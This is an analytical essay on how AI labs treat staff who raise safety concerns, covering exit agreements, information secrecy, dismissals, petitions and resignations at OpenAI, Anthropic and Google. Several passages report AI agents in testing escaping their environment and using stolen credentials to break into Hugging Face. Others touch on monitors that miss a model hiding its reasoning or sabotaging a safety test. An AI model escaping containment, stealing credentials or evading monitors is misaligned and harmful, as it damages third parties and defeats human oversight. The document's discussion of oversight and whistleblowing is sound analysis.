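The secrecy clause made the promise not to criticize more harmful, because outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who said nothing critical were content or had signed away the right to complain. Current employees couldn't tell either, since a former colleague could not explain why she was avoiding the subject.

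Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, including some that Altman had signed in April 2023. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. In that case, either nobody who understood the terms had objected, or the objection hadn't reached him.

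Vox also reported that departing staff had as little as seven days to sign and that OpenAI could exclude former employees from its share sales. Even if OpenAI never meant to use these powers, an employee with a week to decide had good reason to take them seriously.

Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

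Growth probably makes terms like these easier to overlook. The founders of a 30-person company are likely to know what a departing colleague has signed. A larger company uses a standard form, so it can silence hundreds of people without anyone considering whether each of them should be free to speak.

### Severance terms at Anthropic

The controversy led people to ask about other labs. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, but that they conflicted with its mission and it had begun removing them in June. He added that the company would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had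 signed one could say so.

McCandlish added that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it.

These terms put less pressure on people than OpenAI's did, because those who refused to sign lost severance pay but not equity they had already earned. Still, companies tend to offer severance to people they have asked to leave, who may know the most about what happens to critics. Since October 2024, Anthropic has promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement terms will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the terms exist. That is a better safeguard than a promise not to enforce the terms, because a former employee can't be sure that future executives will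 keep it.

### Restricted access to information

Employees can't warn anyone about a test result they never see. Labs have good reason to limit access, since a competitor or foreign government could gain a great deal by stealing a model or the methods behind it. The chance of a leak also rises with headcount, so leaders who once shared everything with all staff tend to restrict access as the company grows.

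The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened a practice called "information tenting", under which only people admitted to a project may discuss it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that colleagues were on the project before talking about it in shared offices.

Suppose a test has a subtle flaw, and each employee who reads the results has a 1% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one person notices is 63% if 100 people read the results, but only 10% if ten do. The real drop is probably smaller, because a sensible lab would share the results with the ten people most likely to spot a problem. But those people will often have designed the test, and they may share its assumptions.

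Tenting also makes it harder to consult a colleague. A researcher who is unsure whether a result is odd would normally ask a friend on another team. If her friend isn't in the tent, she has to choose between breaking a rule and asking someone on her own project, who may have a stake in the answer.

Secrecy can also slow the publication of research. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Some risk research contains details a lab should protect, but lobbyists are poorly placed to judge which ones.

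### Written words that may end up in court

A large company has more customers, competitors and regulators than a small one, so more people might sue or investigate it, and they can often obtain its internal messages. An engineer who writes "I think this launch is reckless" may give her manager useful information and also create evidence against her employer.

Google has the best-documented response to this problem. According to a 2024 New York Times investigation, a 2008 company memo advised employees to think twice before writing about "hot topics" and told them, "Don't comment before you have all the facts." Google also set internal chats to disappear after a day by default. The memo put in writing a rule much like the one people learn for themselves, that they shouldn't speak without solid data.

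Three federal judges later criticized the results:

- In 2023 James Donato, who heard a lawsuit by the game company Epic, found that Google had failed to preserve relevant chats and had largely left employees to decide for themselves what to save.
- In 2024 Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that it had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". Google had told staff to avoid certain antitrust terms and to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. He declined to impose a penalty for the deleted chats.
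- In 2025 Leonie Brinkema, in a case about online advertising, criticized Google both for failing to preserve chats and for misusing the confidentiality of communications with lawyers.

These findings are strong evidence that a company can teach thousands of people to write less frankly. They aren't evidence that Google's executives missed bad news, because employees could still talk in person and most of the disputed language concerned competition rather than safety. But a spoken warning is easier to forget and harder to pass accurately through several layers of management. If it is ignored, the person who gave it may also struggle to prove that she gave it.

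Senior people at AI labs also worry that what they write will be exposed. In a 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo about Altman that he had sent to independent board members in 2023. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, but lawyers still questioned him about the memo.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, mentions that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. She doesn't describe any change in how employees write in response. Google's history makes such a change plausible, since investigators interested in safety would look for the doubts that a tester ought to write down.

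Anthropic's stock listing could have a similar effect, though this is also an inference, not a reported finding. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if executives knew about a serious risk and misled investors, and an employee's frank memo could be evidence of what they knew. But a listing also lets former employees sell their vested shares on a public market, so they depend less on the company's permission to sell.

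A lab that discourages written doubts may also weaken its legal position. The legal danger comes from warnings that nobody answered, since a dated warning followed by a reasoned reply is decent evidence that management took the risk seriously.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the stated reason was leaking, but that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

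Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. In 2023 he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason.

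He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that sharing documents this way was normal at the time. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused.

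OpenAI told the New York Times that the security concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Outsiders haven't seen the document or the records of the decision, so they can't tell which account is right. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, employees had reason to fear writing to the board, the body most able to overrule executives.

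### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Their colleague Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

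All three spoke openly about AI risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes several of their posts from September, some written after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

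OpenAI dismissed them about three weeks later. It said on October 1 that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The alleged violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

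On October 8 the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They also posted the reasons they said OpenAI had given for firing them, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

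| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
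| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she clicked by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, without telling him which messages were at fault. The three also denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. They argued that they had no motive to leak it, because the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits. Colleagues were also circulating a rumor that the three had shared a memo meant for the board. The three said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

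OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not publish specific examples.

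### What the two sides dispute

The two sides agree more about what OpenAI should do in the future than about what has already happened. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. The research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations.

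They disagree about whether the three mishandled sensitive information, whether the rules were clear, and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Both could be partly right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled rules for an unprecedented investigation. The general policy would then seem to forbid some of what Korbak's job required.

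The suspicious timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because safety researchers are more likely than most employees to criticize the company and to work with outsiders. They would be overrepresented in dismissals for sharing information even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly. How OpenAI treated similar violations by people who hadn't criticized it would be better evidence. Its explanation would be more convincing if it dismissed them too, and the researchers' explanation would be more convincing if it only warned them.

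Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood. The report is secondhand and ambiguous, since people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and Redwood was part of the authorized investigation. If the messages are gone, the researchers can't use them to show that they shared nothing secret, just as a Google employee can't use a deleted chat to prove she gave a warning.

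The law probably offers the three researchers little help. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report within their company, but not those who tell private groups or the press. Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety organizations probably shouldn't have legal protection. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly because he didn't know what the researchers had shared.

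### Unclear rules and broken trust

Korbak and colleagues were most concerned about the people still working at OpenAI. They argued that if employees can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

Employees who have to guess which outside contacts are forbidden may give up permitted ones too. For example, a researcher has ten kinds of contact with outside evaluators, and her company considers one of them a reason for dismissal. She values each kind at 2, and losing her job would do her a harm of 50. If she knows which kind is forbidden, she drops it and keeps the other nine. If she doesn't, each carries a 10% risk of dismissal and an expected harm of 5, so she drops all ten, and the company loses nine useful kinds of contact that it never meant to prohibit.

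She may also become less candid inside the company. If she doesn't know whether her colleagues lost their jobs for sharing secrets or for criticizing executives, it's safest to avoid both. A statement that the company doesn't punish people for raising concerns helps only if she believes it, and she can't check it without knowing what the three did. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting employees' privacy, avoiding lawsuits or keeping the secrets from spreading. It could still describe the forbidden conduct in general terms, without naming anyone.

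OpenAI argues that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". This is a serious argument, partly because secrecy can protect safety, since someone who steals a dangerous model can remove its safeguards. Executives who expect leaks will also show sensitive results to fewer people, so one careless employee can reduce what all the others know. Google's chief executive gave leaks as a reason for cutting back the company's all-staff meetings.

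But employees have to trust the company too. A researcher who tells an executive about an embarrassing failure trusts him not to dismiss her later on a pretext. If OpenAI was right to dismiss the three but explained it badly, it may have protected its secrets but discouraged employees who had done nothing wrong from giving warnings. Korbak and colleagues warned of this chilling effect from outside the company, and they had an obvious interest in the argument. An anonymous survey of safety staff, compared with one from before the dismissals, would be better evidence.

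### After the dismissals

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on October 29. According to Constantin, they asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They requested answers by November 13.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the warning reached people with the power to act, and protecting the employees from retaliation would not have been enough to fix the problem.

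The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on November 16 the company announced agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

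This is narrower than the employee-like access Altman had promised outside evaluators in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements didn't meet that commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed with him. The agreements do include protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and publication, and the dismissed researchers had asked for written rules on such matters, among other things.

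### Rules for protecting both secrets and warnings

A lab could list what staff may never share outside the company, such as model weights, security details and unreleased training methods. A second list could name the outside evaluators staff may speak to and the subjects they may discuss. For cases that fit neither list, an employee should be able to ask a named person and get a written answer the same day. The lab shouldn't be able to dismiss her later for following that answer.

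Evaluators can protect secrets by working under confidentiality agreements, as METR does when it reads unredacted reports. A tester at a lab can then show METR a result too sensitive to publish. But the lab shouldn't keep a record of what she told METR where her manager can read it.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is a useful model for letting people give a warning without making a secret public. It protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover dangers that break no law, or disclosures to evaluators such as METR, which is neither a government body nor a law firm. A lab could promise the same protection by contract for disclosures about safety concerns and for disclosures to approved evaluators.

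A lab can write exit agreements that protect specific secrets without banning criticism and that let people reveal the terms. It can also let departing employees keep their vested equity whether or not they sign. Unvested equity is harder to protect, because a company that let everyone keep it after leaving would lose much of its power to retain staff. A lab could instead set aside a dismissed employee's unvested shares while an outsider reviews her claim of retaliation, and return them if the claim succeeds.

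A lab could keep every written warning and reply that bears on a release decision, and tell staff plainly that a frank warning won't count against them, even if it later embarrasses the company in court. It could let ordinary chat messages expire unless a lawsuit or investigation requires the company to preserve them.

Dismissals need a separate check, because a lab can use a real violation as a pretext for retaliation. A lab could require managers to give the evidence to a board member or outside lawyer who had no part in the dispute before they dismiss anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer would compare the case with how the lab had treated similar violations by other employees. The employee would get the grounds in writing and a chance to answer them. The lab can suspend her access to sensitive systems in the meantime, so a week-long review would not put its secrets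 at greater risk.

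## Petitions, resignations and public disagreement by staff

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Three weeks before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, he wrote on X that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI much smarter than people. He was still in the job in late November.

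### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains how leaving an organization and speaking up inside it affect each other. Hirschman had wondered why Nigeria's state railway served its customers so badly even though trucks competed with it. He concluded that competition had made the problem worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway because the government covered its deficits.

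The threat of leaving can make a complaint more effective, but only while the person making it still works there. Suppose six researchers ask for a one-week delay that would cost their lab $2 million. If there is a 10% chance that they will quit over a refusal, and replacing them would cost $30 million, refusing has an expected cost of $3 million, so the executives do better to agree. Once the six have quit, the executives gain nothing by agreeing, and nobody remains on the team to ask for the delay.

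Fast growth weakens the threat of resignation, much as the railway's subsidy did. Anthropic added more than ten people a day on average between February and September 2026, so a researcher can leave without anyone outside her team noticing.

Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives them time to argue. But he thought loyalty could be dangerous when an organization can harm everyone, including people who have left. Its members may feel they must stay to prevent the worst, and leaving gets harder as things get worse. An employee who thinks her lab could cause a catastrophe would still be exposed to it after resigning.

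In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. According to Allwork.Space (2023), more than 730 employees threatened to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and Greg Brockman, the company's president. OpenAI then had about 770 staff. The threat was believable because Microsoft had announced a new AI team under Altman, and some staff had already joined it, Fortune (2023) reported. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. The staff had used their power to stop the board from holding an executive to account over his candor.

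Six months later, several of the people most concerned about safety left OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him; and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher (Fortune, 2024). As he left, Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This reached many more people than saying it in a meeting would have, but he could no longer object to OpenAI's next release from inside the company. He then went to work for Anthropic, a competitor.

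### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that made four requests of AI companies. TechRepublic reported that all the signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

| Request | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Don't use agreements to stop people criticizing the company over risks | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic |
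| Provide an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent organization | Partly met: both labs accept anonymous reports, but neither has set up an anonymous route to an independent organization |
| Support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets | Partly met: many staff criticize the labs under their own names, but the limits are in dispute |
| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Apparently not met at either lab; EU law gives some protection |

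The letter probably deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI had begun dropping its exit terms two weeks earlier, after press reports about them, and California now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel. Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests for years, told TechRepublic at the time that open letters from employees "don't amount to much" without public support. The record since then mostly fits her view, since the labs made the most progress where journalists or legislators also pressed them.

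### A petition that chief executives signed

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work. The statement had 1,134 signers on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171.

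Many of the signers were not dissenting from their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with several of the company's other founders, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the petition from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argued against the petition's approach the same day, so signers there, including the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, were contradicting their boss.

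The petition also asked the government to act, which did not commit the labs to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

Schulman also gave a better reason to sign, which was that it would create common knowledge. A view is common knowledge when everyone knows it is widespread and knows that others know it too. After July, an employee who had assumed her worry about the pace of AI was unusual could find colleagues among more than a thousand names on a public list. In Asch's experiments, having one ally made it much easier for people to disagree with the group.

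### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

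A reporter who interviewed Coxon told PBS, in a program carried by the Minnesota station TPT, that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up the shares makes it harder to suspect him of promoting the company, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

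The researcher told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarized his complaint as twofold: the labs' safety work is real but inadequate for the pressure they are under, and private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Anthropic's channel for reporting violations doesn't cover a complaint like this, which alleges no broken rule or hidden test result.

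Hubinger replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate". But Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not agree that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and he stayed at the company.

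Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In the essay, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and proposed that companies, and then governments, coordinate on limits. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

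paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was too harsh even then, because evaluators with wide access can publish embarrassing findings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had a different objection, which was that the industry shouldn't be trusted to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

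### OpenAI staff and Greg Brockman's donations

Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, and it campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI.

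Some OpenAI researchers criticized the group openly, and others may have shown their disagreement through donations. In August, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations had diverged from their leaders' and resembled those of Anthropic's staff (*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). Donations are useful evidence because donors spend their own money and outsiders can check the records without access to a company's internal messages.

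*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the staff pressure behind the change. Staff clearly disagreed with Brockman, but their pressure may not have been enough on its own, because he had also faced strong criticism from outside the company and an election was five weeks away.

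Employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the debate among staff but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. People close to the companies said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and preferred to shape rules they could no longer prevent.

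A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Because the source disliked the researchers' influence, the complaint is somewhat better evidence of it than claims by the researchers themselves, who may exaggerate it.

### Employees who called executives out of touch

By November the argument had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep these models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first, or felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

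OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

In a September post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers sounded sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. If he was right, the executives already knew about the general danger, but they might not have known particulars, such as how often a monitoring system misses a model that is hiding its reasoning. A tester's doubt about one monitor probably wouldn't reach them through six layers of management, although a warning as short and memorable as "AI might kill everyone" would.

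The employees may instead have meant that executives knew the details and weighed them differently. A lab could find out by having testers and executives each write down their estimate of the same thing, such as the chance that its monitoring would catch a model sabotaging a safety test. If the testers put it at 60% and the executives at 90%, information is getting lost before it reaches the executives. If both say 60% and still disagree about training the next model, the executives have received the warning, and more reporting channels won't resolve the disagreement.

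### What public disagreement says about candor

An optimist would point out that OpenAI's staff signed anonymously in 2024, when the company had just over 1,000 people. By 2026 it was about four times as large, and many employees posted far more alarming opinions under their own names. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for its central problem, and he kept a senior job there. Few large companies would tolerate that, so at least some people at Anthropic can be very frank despite its growth.

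Most of what people said in public was general. A researcher who gives a probability of extinction reveals no secret and doesn't accuse her manager of anything. Amodei had already signed a statement about losing control of AI, so agreeing with Coxon about the danger was less risky at Anthropic than at a company whose chief executive denied it. The employees who discussed unreleased models and criticized executives in November spoke anonymously. They may have feared for their jobs after the October dismissals or been sharing confidential information. Either way, public posts are a poor guide to whether a tester would tell her team lead that his safeguard doesn't work.

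Staff often disagree publicly to reach voters and governments, so their going public is weak evidence that nobody inside, including the chief executive, would listen. Coxon, for example, didn't describe a warning that managers had ignored in his interview with Mills. He objected partly to a private company making the decision at all, which no internal channel could have fixed.

Leaders may also tolerate dissent because it changes nothing. Hirschman discussed this using former White House official James Thomson's account of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war became known as its doubters. Their colleagues let them object, felt better for having heard the other side, and went ahead. The doubters also felt better for having spoken up, so they stayed. An alignment researcher who posts warnings on X every week could end up in the same position. Ruling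 this out would require finding decisions that changed because of what staff said.

### Whether staff pressure changed decisions

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Worried employees wanted this kind of decision because it delays the model itself.

It is hard to credit staff pressure with the delay. Anthropic's spokesperson had mentioned what was apparently the same delay to Mills six days earlier, so the article about out-of-touch executives can't have caused it. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: how fast AI was improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face. He didn't mention staff pressure, and he had signed the petition before Coxon resigned. Employees and executives were watching the same events and may have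 reached similar conclusions independently.

Leaders also have reason to leave staff pressure out of their explanations, because admitting it would invite more. And employees could have influenced Amodei long before September through his talks and Slack channel, without any public dispute. If so, raising concerns internally worked well, but outsiders would see little evidence of it.

The delay may also matter less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, someone who thinks it is easy to agree with dissenters could count the delay as further evidence, although six extra weeks can still improve that model's security.

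The evidence that staff influenced decisions is best for Brockman's donations and fairly good for OpenAI's positions on regulation. It is weak for decisions about training and releasing models, which matter most for safety. Either lab could produce better evidence by recording, for each major decision, what executives planned before hearing from staff, what staff objected to, and what executives finally did.

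### Why scarce researchers can speak

The employees in these stories are unusually hard to replace. Curi reports that pay for elite researchers has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let them post fairly freely on X. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. A researcher whom other labs want to hire risks little by disagreeing with her manager, who has good reason to hear her out.

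The earlier comparison of expected benefit and harm shows how much this matters. In this invented example, a famous researcher and a contractor both learn that a safety test is flawed and care equally about fixing it.

| | Sought-after researcher | Contract tester |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that speaking changes the decision | 20% | 2% |
| Value of the change | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing the job | 2% | 20% |
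| Harm from losing it | 20 | 50 |
| Expected benefit minus expected harm | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.2 − 10 = −9.8 |

Only the researcher speaks up, although the contractor knows the same thing. The contractor may know more, because testing and rating models all day is a good way to notice odd behavior.

Contractors have reason to think their position is weak. In September 2025 WIRED reported that more than 200 people who rated and improved the output of Google's AI products had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and working conditions. They worked for an outside firm, which Google said was responsible for their employment. The dispute wasn't about safety, but contractors with safety concerns are employed under the same arrangement. Even the NRC doesn't let contractors appeal when it rejects their objections.

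Many junior employees have little vested equity and no public reputation, and some depend on their employer for a visa. A foreign worker in the United States on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A worker in that position can't safely write what Hubinger wrote, even if she is as worried as he is.

A lab that judges its candor by its most outspoken researchers will overestimate it. It would do better to survey contractors and first-year staff separately, and to let both use the same reporting channels as everyone else. Senior researchers can help by asking junior colleagues what they have noticed and, with their permission, raising it themselves. This is most useful when the senior researcher works on another team and has no stake in the answer.

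Even star researchers may lose the leverage they get from threatening to quit. The petition's signers warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems can do most of a star researcher's work, the company loses much less when she leaves. That could happen at the stage of AI development when her warnings matter most. Researchers who want protection for dissent would be wise to bargain for it now, in written contracts that also cover junior and contract staff.
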